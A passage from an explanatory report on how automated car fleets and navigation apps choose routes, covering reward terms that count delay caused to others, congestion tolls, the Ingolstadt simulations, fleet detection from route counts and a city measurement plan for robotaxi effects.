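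Exploration also affects measurements. Suppose the automated cars in the last row of the table still picked a road at random on a tenth of days. One in twenty would then be on A instead of B, raising the mean trip from 22.80 to 22.93 minutes and removing a quarter of the saving. Researchers can avoid this by switching exploration off in the test period, but the cars still explore during training, and would also do so if trained on public roads.

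Deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, the size of the neural network and how quickly exploration declines. An algorithm that fails at its standard settings may succeed after tuning, so comparing algorithms at their standard settings can mislead. Tuning only the favoured algorithm is no better, because the results then partly reflect how much effort went into tuning each one.

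Results can also vary widely between runs by chance, because the networks start from random values and explore at random. If an algorithm beats the human baseline in two runs out of three, its true success rate could be between 9% and 99% (a 95% confidence interval). With four out of five, the range is still 28% to 99%. Simulations of whole cities are slow, so researchers are tempted to run only a few.

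Fixed demand makes the task too easy. If the same cars leave at the same second every day, each can learn to respond well to that timetable without learning anything about traffic in general. Psarou and colleagues found failures in the two-route network after they varied the departure times, so this matters even with 22 vehicles.

### Would better algorithms or earlier training solve the problem?

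These failures may be temporary. Simple rules from the theory of daily learning already bring traffic close to equilibrium, some of them provably, and the benchmark's simulated human drivers settle on routes without a neural network. Changing a car's reward to account for the delay it causes can speed up learning. A company could also train its cars in simulation before releasing them, so commuters would not have to endure thousands of days of trial and error.

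Psarou and colleagues argue that simulated training can't be relied on entirely, because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. Cars would have to keep learning in real traffic, where their mistakes could lengthen trips and raise emissions, and where people would respond unpredictably. Central training improves convergence in some cases, but it raises a privacy problem because it uses data on travellers' destinations. The researchers therefore want city authorities to work with the machine-learning community to monitor and evaluate the routing algorithms that car companies propose.

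This answer is convincing for a fleet meant to steer traffic, because its best policy depends on how humans react. In the table, a wrong assumption about human behaviour eliminated the entire saving. The answer is less convincing for cars designed only to find their own fastest route, which need current travel times and a cautious updating rule but no model of other drivers.

Psarou and colleagues also make their warning conditional on companies using multi-agent reinforcement learning to choose routes for many cars at once. A company would have little reason to release a learned policy that made its cars' trips slower than an ordinary navigation program would. But a company tests its own cars' travel times, and may not notice or care when other drivers' trips get longer. This is the strongest reason for outside evaluation, and it would remain even if the algorithms learned perfectly, since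 a small selfish fleet can save time while human drivers are delayed.

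## Changing the reward so that automated cars count the delay they cause

Most of the cars in the last section learned from a reward that counted only their own travel time. A designer can also subtract the delay a car causes others, so that the car learns to avoid causing it. Economists long ago proposed a toll to make the same correction for human drivers.

### Tolls for drivers who are still learning

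If drivers in the running example pay a toll equal to the delay they cause others, time plus toll is 60x − 30 minutes greater on A than on B. This difference is zero at the system optimum, x = 1/2.

*Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing* (Sandholm, 2002) proved that such tolls also lead learning drivers to the optimum. If each road's toll always matches the external delay at current traffic, drivers reach the optimum from any starting point under every continuous rule that satisfies positive correlation and noncomplacency. These tolls make total travel time the potential function, so switches that reduce a driver's combined time and toll cost also reduce total travel time. The planner doesn't need to know how many people want to travel, because each toll depends only on that road's traffic and travel-time curve. Once traffic has settled, the planner can fix the tolls at their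 final values, and drivers will still return to the optimum after a disturbance.

With daily steps, tolls that change with traffic make overshooting more likely, because a busy road becomes slower and more expensive at the same time. For drivers who learn by multiplicative weights, the limit on η under the slope test is 0.3 without tolls, 0.27 with fixed tolls of 10 and 5 minutes, and 0.13 with tolls that change every day. One remedy is to adjust the tolls more slowly than drivers learn. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) shows that traffic and tolls then end up close to the optimum on parallel roads with random demand.

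Tolls can leave drivers worse off even when they shorten trips. At the optimum of the running example, each driver's travel time and toll add up to 30 minutes, compared with 23.33 minutes before tolls. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) cites a proof by Cole and colleagues that, if tolls count as a cost, marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement on any network with linear travel times. Sandholm's prices can avoid this by combining tolls with subsidies. In the running example, drivers on A would pay 2.5 minutes and drivers on B would receive 2.5. The planner would collect nothing overall, and each driver would bear a total of 22.5 minutes.

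The right toll is harder to set when drivers value time differently, because the cost of a delay then depends on whom it affects, and a planner who only counts cars can't see that. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) shows that even a planner who knew the mix of drivers on every road, and always charged the current external cost, might not bring traffic to the optimum. Fujishima's alternative is to set the toll as if the mix on each road were already optimal, which provably works for two groups of drivers on a simple network.

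Automated cars avoid several of these problems. The charge exists only in the car's program, so nobody pays it, and the designer decides how much a minute of other people's time counts. But the program changes only the automated cars' choices. In the running example, human drivers cancel the effect until α exceeds 1/3, and on some other networks a few altruistic cars lengthen the average trip. Sharon and colleagues suggest opt-in tolls because public opposition deters officials from charging everyone, but these tolls have the same weakness, since they change only the choices of drivers who opt in.

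### Measuring the delay a car adds

The reward has two parts:

reward = −(own travel time) − w × (delay the car adds to all other trips)

To find the second part, the program simulates the same day again without that car and keeps the other cars' routes and departure times the same. It then adds up how much shorter their trips become. With 667 of 1,000 cars on A, removing one of them saves each of the other 666 about 0.02 minutes, or 13.3 minutes in total. Removing a car from B saves 3.3 minutes. At w = 1, the rewards are therefore about −36.7 on A and −26.7 on B, the negatives of the marginal costs. At w = 0.1, they are −24.7 and −23.7, so B still gives the car the higher reward.

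This is closely related to the difference reward, which *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion* (Tumer, Welch and Agogino, 2008) defines as the whole system's performance minus what it would be without the agent. If performance is negative total travel time, the difference reward is the formula above with w = 1. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any choice that improves the agent's reward improves the system's performance by the same amount.

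Subtracting also removes much of the noise that other agents cause. In the earlier example with a shared reward, a car needed roughly 150 days on each road to detect its own effect. At the user equilibrium, the difference rewards for the two roads are 10 minutes apart, and the other learners' exploration typically shifts each reward by less than 0.2 minutes, so a single day on each road would be enough.

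Tumer and colleagues tested the idea on drivers who choose when to leave. Those who learned from a difference reward came closer to their preferred arrival times than drivers who pursued those times directly. Congestion in this model is severe. If 500 cars choose a time slot with room for 250, only about 91 get through, so avoiding a jam helps nearly everybody. But on roads like those in the running example, a car that spares others a delay usually has a longer trip itself.

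The main drawback is computing time, since every automated car needs an extra simulation for every day of training. With 414 cars and 10,000 days, that is 4.14 million runs, although they can run in parallel. Proper and Tumer, in *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, instead trained a model to predict the whole system's performance and used it to calculate difference rewards quickly in two air traffic control problems. Cars that kept learning on public roads would also need a simulator or a model of this kind, because nobody can repeat a real day with one car removed.

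### Faster learning on the two-route network

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, tried the added term on the test network with 22 drivers, ten of them automated. They used MAPPO, IDQN and UCB, a simple method that rates little-tried routes optimistically. With the added term, the cars came close to the optimum after about 100 days. The table gives mean travel times after training, in seconds.

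| Algorithm | Automated cars, selfish | Automated cars, term added | Humans, selfish | Humans, term added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 51.2 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 57.7 | 64.4 | 51.1 |
| IDQN | 64.1 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 51.7 |

The term clearly speeds up learning here, but the network makes this easy because the pattern of routes that is best for everyone is also best for each car. The researchers also used an unusual version of the term, compressing each delay to a value between −1 and 1 before adding them up and multiplying the sum by 200. Holding up one other driver for two seconds therefore counted as much as 193 seconds of the car's own time, on trips that last about a minute.

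Psarou and colleagues also argue that the term leaves the equilibrium unchanged. They checked all 1,024 combinations of choices in this network and found the same single equilibrium with and without it. But their general proof assumes that any switch that shortens a car's own trip also reduces the total travel time of the other cars. That is false in the running example, where at x = 0.6 a car that moves from B to A saves about 2 minutes but adds about 8 minutes to the others' total. In that example, the term does move the equilibrium, as a toll would.

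On the map of St. Arnoult, where private and public interests differ, changing the reward had a tiny effect. With ten automated cars among 111, total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, which is less than the variation between runs. Six of the ten automated cars had shorter trips than under selfish routing, and four had longer ones.

### Ingolstadt and Provins

A larger test followed in October 2026. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, each with four possible routes. Human drivers learned for 300 days. Automated cars then replaced some of the human drivers and trained for 10,000 days with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes cars more likely to choose routes that have earned better rewards. The researchers measured travel times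 over another 100 days.

The next table shows the results for Ingolstadt with 40% of cars automated. Changes are relative to the all-human network, and a plus sign means longer trips. The last column includes the runs needed to rank cars by influence.

| Cars that count the delay they cause (w = 0.1) | Humans | Automated cars | All vehicles | Extra simulation runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% | – |
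| All automated cars | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% | 4.14 million |
| Most influential 50% | +1.17% | −3.78% | −0.81% | 2.87 million |
| Most influential 40% | +1.25% | −3.78% | −0.76% | 2.46 million |
| Most influential 10% | +1.50% | −3.78% | −0.61% | 1.22 million |
| Random 10% | +1.60% | −3.75% | −0.54% | 0.42 million |

When all automated cars counted the delay they caused, the time human drivers lost shrank by about a third. On a 20-minute trip, selfish routing delayed a human driver by 20 seconds, and the added reward term cut that delay to 13 seconds.

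These are averages over only three runs with different random seeds. The improvement for humans, 0.6 percentage points, is about three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably real. The automated cars' extra gain of 0.05 points is negligible next to a standard deviation of about 0.7. Psarou and colleagues describe automated cars as better off when they act socially, but the Ingolstadt figures support only the weaker claim that acting socially did not make them measurably worse off on average.

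### Why larger weights backfired

Doubling w to 0.2 in Ingolstadt helped humans by only another 0.1 points and left the automated cars 1.3 points worse off. The overall saving fell to about 0.4%, slightly less than with selfish routing. At w = 0.5 in Ingolstadt and w = 1 in Provins, automated cars and traffic as a whole did worse still.

This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. When human drivers' routes are fixed, the running example improves steadily as w rises to 1, where each car's reward matches the effect of its choice on total travel time. The problem is therefore probably how the cars learn, not the goal they are given. Psarou and colleagues report that the cars' route choices shift as w grows but give no further explanation.

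There are at least two plausible explanations. One is noise, since the added term sums small changes in about a thousand other trips, while the car's own travel time is a single number. The cars also observe estimates of each route's travel time, but not of the delay they would cause there. Another is overshooting. Each rerun assumes that all other cars keep their routes, but hundreds of them are learning from the same signal. A larger w makes them react more strongly to it. In the running example, raising w from 0 to 1 has the same effect on stability as doubling the learning step. Averaging several reruns or lowering the learning rate would help test these explanations.

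### What ranking the cars saved, and who paid

To save computing time, the researchers gave the new reward only to the most influential cars. They simulated 800,000 days with different combinations of routes and ranked the cars by how much average total travel time differed between each car's four routes. Giving the new reward to the top 40% kept 68% of the benefit for human drivers and needed about 40% fewer extra runs.

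However, ranking the cars may add little. A random tenth of the cars achieved a tenth of the full benefit for humans. If that proportion holds for larger groups, choosing a random 59% of the cars would take the same 2.46 million runs as ranking them and choosing the top 40%, and the benefit would be about 0.36 points instead of 0.41. Ranking looks better if a researcher can reuse the ranking for many training runs.

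The improvement left the most influential cars worse off. When only the top 10% counted the delay they caused, their trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. Part of this gap may come from the cars' origins and destinations, because influential cars might have gained less anyway. The random group allows a fairer comparison. Its cars' trips became 3.45% shorter, compared with 3.78% for the selfish cars, so a typical car gives up about a third of a percentage point by counting the delay it causes.

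### Would the benefit last, and who would choose it?

In both studies, human drivers stopped learning before the automated cars started, which can exaggerate both benefits and harm, as shown by the earlier example in which humans did not adapt. If drivers in Ingolstadt kept adapting, they might cancel part of the benefit, or they might reduce the harm from selfish routing that the new reward is meant to correct. Finding out would require repeating the experiment with human drivers who keep learning.

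Psarou and colleagues also give no reason for an operator to adopt the reward when it leaves some of its passengers worse off. But an operator has a reason to count the delay its cars cause one another. In the two-route network, counting only that delay worked about as well as counting everyone's. In St. Arnoult, it shortened the automated cars' trips by 0.2% and left total travel time practically unchanged. The Ingolstadt study doesn't test it, so it is unclear how much of the benefit for humans a self-interested operator would provide.

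For the rest, a city would have to require the reward or compensate the passengers who lose time. One way would be payments like Sandholm's. Psarou is studying another, called karma, in which travellers bid for routes with an artificial currency so that wealthier people can't just buy the fastest ones.

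## Looking for the shift on real roads

The models predict that automated cars change traffic once there are enough of them, so a check on real roads starts with counting them. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg's figures for September 2026, cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

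### The automated share today

A robotaxi drives much further in a day than a private car, so α is better estimated from miles than from vehicle counts. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) data showing that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state from July to September 2026, or about 362,000 a day. Caltrans' *California Public Road Data 2024* (2025) gives the total for all vehicles. The table divides Waymo's miles between the two main regions in proportion to fleet size.

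| Area | Waymo's daily miles | All vehicles' daily miles | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| City of San Francisco, if the region's fleet never left it | 207,000 | 7.0 million | 2.9% |
| San Francisco–Oakland and San Jose urban areas | 207,000 | 90 million | 0.2% |
| Los Angeles urban area | 155,000 | 234 million | 0.07% |
| California | 362,000 | 891 million | 0.04% |

The first row is too high, because Waymo's local service area is about seven times the size of San Francisco. But many of the cars work in the city. When a power cut hit nearly a third of it on 20 December 2025, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to a Waymo filing (2026). A reasonable guess for the city is 1% to 3%.

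Public data don't include a count of robotaxi trips for San Francisco alone. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025) reports that ride-hailing makes up 2.1% of all trips to, from and within the city, or about 4% of trips by car. Even a robotaxi service as large as all ride-hailing would therefore carry a small share of trips.

Most of the effects in the models need far more automated cars. In the running example, altruistic cars start to shorten trips at α = 1/3, and a self-interested fleet does so at α = 1/2. Enforcing the system optimum took 13% of traffic in the easiest of the six test networks, and the fast learners destabilised traffic at 18%. If human drivers misjudge travel times, even a small selfish fleet has an effect, but at α = 0.03 and s = 5 it would lengthen the average human trip in the running example by only about 3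 seconds.

Empty driving may matter more than routing at this stage. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles from July to September had no rider aboard. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) gives 46% for August 2023 to December 2025. The replacement experiment leaves out any extra traffic from empty driving because it keeps the number of vehicles constant. If each robotaxi ride replaced a private car trip of the same length, a 3% robotaxi share of traffic would include 1.4% that is extra. In the running example, that adds about 7 seconds to a trip, twice the effect of routing. The increase would be smaller if robotaxis mostly replaced ordinary ride-hailing cars, which also drive over 40% of their miles empty.

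The share could soon grow. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that Waymo wants to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If San Francisco's fleet grew in proportion, its share could approach 15%.

### Navigation apps

Algorithms already choose routes for many more cars than Waymo operates. Google Maps has over 2 billion monthly users, according to *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* by Toso, Frasca and Kibangou. A driver who always follows an app's fastest route chooses routes like an automated car with w = 0. Users don't always follow the app's route, and many open the app only for unfamiliar trips, so the number of users doesn't give α directly.

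As more drivers use an app, the average trip time can first fall and then rise. In the running example, suppose that 40% of drivers without an app always take route A out of habit and the other 60% always take route B. App users take whichever route is faster.

| Share of app users | Share on A | App users' time | Other drivers' mean time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | – | 22.80 | 22.80 |
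| 1/6 | 0.500 | 20.00 | 23.00 | 22.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.580 | 21.60 | 23.16 | 22.69 |
| 4/9 and above | 0.667 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |

Habit leaves A underused, and the first app users correct that. When more than one sixth of drivers use the app, they push traffic past the system optimum towards the user equilibrium. When more than a third use it, the average trip takes longer than it did without the app. Drivers who don't use the app lose time from the start. If habit had put more than two thirds of drivers on A, the app would have shortened the average trip however many drivers used it.

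In this example everybody still arrives. Toso and colleagues add a limit on how many cars a road can admit, and find that some of the traffic may not get through. Their model works as follows:

1. Cars arrive on an access road at a constant rate. Some drivers split between two routes in fixed proportions, and the rest follow an app.
2. App users choose by a logit formula that starts from the habitual split. With high compliance, which corresponds to a small s, nearly all of them take the faster route. With low compliance they stay close to the habitual split.
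3. A route admits cars up to its capacity, and fewer once it is congested. Cars that can't enter wait on the access road.
4. The app compares travel times on the two routes, without the wait to enter them.

Toso and colleagues prove that traffic on the routes always approaches a single stable equilibrium. In some cases, however, cars at that equilibrium enter the routes more slowly than they arrive, so the queue on the access road keeps growing. They call this partial demand transfer.

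Suppose 2,000 cars arrive each hour, and the short route can carry 1,000 of them and the long route 2,000. Of the drivers without the app, 30% choose the short route. If the short route stays faster even when full, and all app users follow the app's advice, it reaches capacity once they make up 29% of drivers. At 50%, 1,300 cars an hour try to enter the short route and its queue grows by 300 cars an hour, while the long route carries only 700.

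The failure depends on demand and compliance. If fewer than 1,000 cars an hour arrived, the short route could carry them all. If more than 3,000 arrived, a queue would form whatever the app did, and Toso and colleagues exclude that case. Compliance matters because drivers who follow the app loosely spread out across the routes. If the short route were 5 minutes faster when full, app users with s = 5 would not fill it, even at a 50% share.

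A real app would often detect the queue. If cars waited in a separate lane for the short route, the app could add the delay to that route's travel time and send drivers the other way. If the queue blocked a shared approach, it would delay both routes equally, and the app would still recommend the short one. The result therefore applies best to bottlenecks just after a shared approach. Toso and colleagues also reproduced the effect in Aimsun, a program that simulates individual vehicles, but that is not evidence of how often it happens in cities.

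### Finding a fleet from route counts

A city may want to know where a coordinated fleet is driving but be unable to recognise its cars. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* treats this as an inverse problem, using the total traffic on each route on one day to infer how much of it belongs to the fleet. The city has to know the fleet's size, its goal and the travel-time curves. As in the fleet simulations, the paper assumes that the operator sees where humans are driving before it sends out its own cars.

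For a selfish fleet in the running example, the answer takes one line. Write a for the fleet's traffic on A as a share of all traffic. The operator's condition from the earlier section gives

a = 2/3 + α/3 − x

With α = 0.3 and a count of x = 0.55, fleet cars on A make up 22% of all traffic, and the fleet's remaining 8% is on B. This split can be inferred from the count because the fleet only partly offsets human choices. If more humans take A, the operator moves some of its cars to B, but total traffic on A still rises, so each total corresponds to one human pattern.

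With α = 0.3, a social fleet can offset human choices and hold total traffic on A at the system optimum of x = 1/2 whenever humans on A make up between 20% and 50% of all traffic. The count on A is the same in all these cases, so it can't show where the fleet is. An altruistic fleet, which avoids delaying humans, causes a similar problem. Suppose three roads carry 30, 30 and 40 cars, and 30 of the 100 cars belong to the fleet. The fleet could be on either the first or the second road, because in both cases it would have the road to itself.

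The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the fleet's traffic can be recovered if the operator gives more weight to its own travel time than to human drivers'. This condition covers the selfish, malicious and disruptive goals, which a city would worry about most.

Measurement error limits how useful this is. If the operator gives human travel time a weight of w and its own a weight of 1, an error of one percentage point in x shifts the estimate of a by (1 + w)/(1 − w) points in the running example. The shift is 1 point for a selfish fleet (w = 0), 3 points at w = 0.5 and 19 points at w = 0.9. At today's shares, even a 1-point error in a would be a third or more of the whole fleet.

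A bigger obstacle is that the city must already know the fleet's goal. The count of x = 0.55 fits a selfish fleet with 22% of all traffic on A, but it fits an operator with w = 0.5 and 12% of all traffic on A equally well. The method can locate a fleet whose behaviour the city already understands, but it doesn't show whether drivers are coordinating or why.

Counts from many days might be more informative. In the running example, a selfish operator with perfect foresight halves the daily variation in x that human choices cause, and a social one removes it. A sudden drop in variation after a fleet arrived would therefore be worth investigating, though a popular app with good live data could also cause this.

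### A measurement plan for a city

A city that wants to test the predictions could proceed as follows:

1. Record a baseline of at least a year before fleets grow.
2. Measure travel times on several pairs of alternative routes every weekday, count the cars on them, and keep the full distribution as well as the average.
3. Record human and automated trips separately, matched by origin, destination and departure time.
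4. Take the same measurements in a comparison area with similar traffic and few or no robotaxis.
5. After a sudden change in the fleet, analyse the first two months separately, because drivers may need weeks to adapt.

Researchers can no longer record a robotaxi-free baseline in San Francisco, where robotaxis have offered paid rides around the clock since August 2023, but they still can in other places. CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California in August, and Hubbard notes that the company expects a gradual rollout.

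The comparison area helps rule out data errors as well as background trends. In August and September 2023, when speeds in San Francisco normally fall, data SFCTA buys from the company INRIX showed them rising. SFCTA found no event to explain the rise and suspects a fault in the data, which INRIX has not confirmed. Paid round-the-clock robotaxi service was approved that August, so a simple before-and-after study might have attributed the faster traffic to robotaxis. A comparison area measured by the same company would probably have shown the same jump.

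For step 3, the city needs each robotaxi trip's start and end zones, departure time, route and travel time, and whether a passenger was aboard. It also needs to know when the operator changed its routing software and what the software minimises. Abdelhalim reports that California's public files contain monthly totals of trips, passengers and miles, but that much of the rest is redacted because operators claim confidentiality. SFCTA complains that the data are too incomplete and inconsistent for informed decisions. Waymo's filing on the power cut shows that an operator can produce detailed figures for one area and a few hours, although the company said that disclosing them did not waive its confidentiality claims elsewhere.

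### What size of effect would show up

SFCTA publishes a buffer index, the extra time a traveller must allow to be late no more than about once a month. In 2025 it was 20–22% of the average trip on main streets and 57–61% on freeways at peak hours. If travel times were normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 13% on main streets and 36% on freeways. With the same error risks as in Wardrop's calculation, the smallest change that a city could reliably detect on one road would be:

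| Measurement before and after | Main street | Freeway |
|---|---|---|
| April and May, about 40 weekdays | 10% | 29% |
| A full year, about 250 weekdays | 4% | 12% |

Averaging over many roads lowers these figures, but by less than it would if the roads varied independently, because rain and large events affect them all at once. Using a comparison area removes some of that shared variation, but speeds in different areas also diverge for reasons unrelated to robotaxis. Between 2024 and 2025, peak speeds on main streets fell by 4% across San Francisco and by 6–7% downtown. A difference of 2 or 3 percentage points between two areas is therefore unremarkable. With a careful plan, researchers could attribute a change of perhaps 5% to a fleet, but not a change of 1%.

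Most of the predicted effects of routing on human drivers are smaller than that. Selfish cars lengthened human trips by 1.6% at a 10% share in the two-route simulation, and by 1.7% at a 40% share in Ingolstadt. A city could miss either increase in its average travel times. Deliberate or accidental oscillation would be easier to find, since it can change a road's travel time by many minutes from one day to the next. Detecting these swings is the main reason to keep the full distribution of travel times.

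Comparing matched trips can detect much smaller differences, because human and automated cars face the same weather and traffic. If individual trip times have a standard deviation of 25%, detecting the 8% fleet advantage in the two-route simulation would take about 250 trips of each kind, and detecting a 1% advantage would take about 16,000. Waymo completes about 51,000 rides a day in California. The city would have to compare routes as well as times, since a robotaxi may be slower only because it drives more cautiously. A fleet advantage also doesn't show whether human drivers have lost time compared with the baseline.

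Sudden changes in where a fleet may drive offer another test. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months before the end of July 2026, and KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports a new halt in November. Each halt pushed the fleet's freeway trips onto other streets from a known date, so a city could compare traffic on streets beside the freeways with traffic on streets further away. The effect is probably too small to see at the fleet's current share of traffic, but the comparison would be more informative if another halt happened when the fleet was five times as large.
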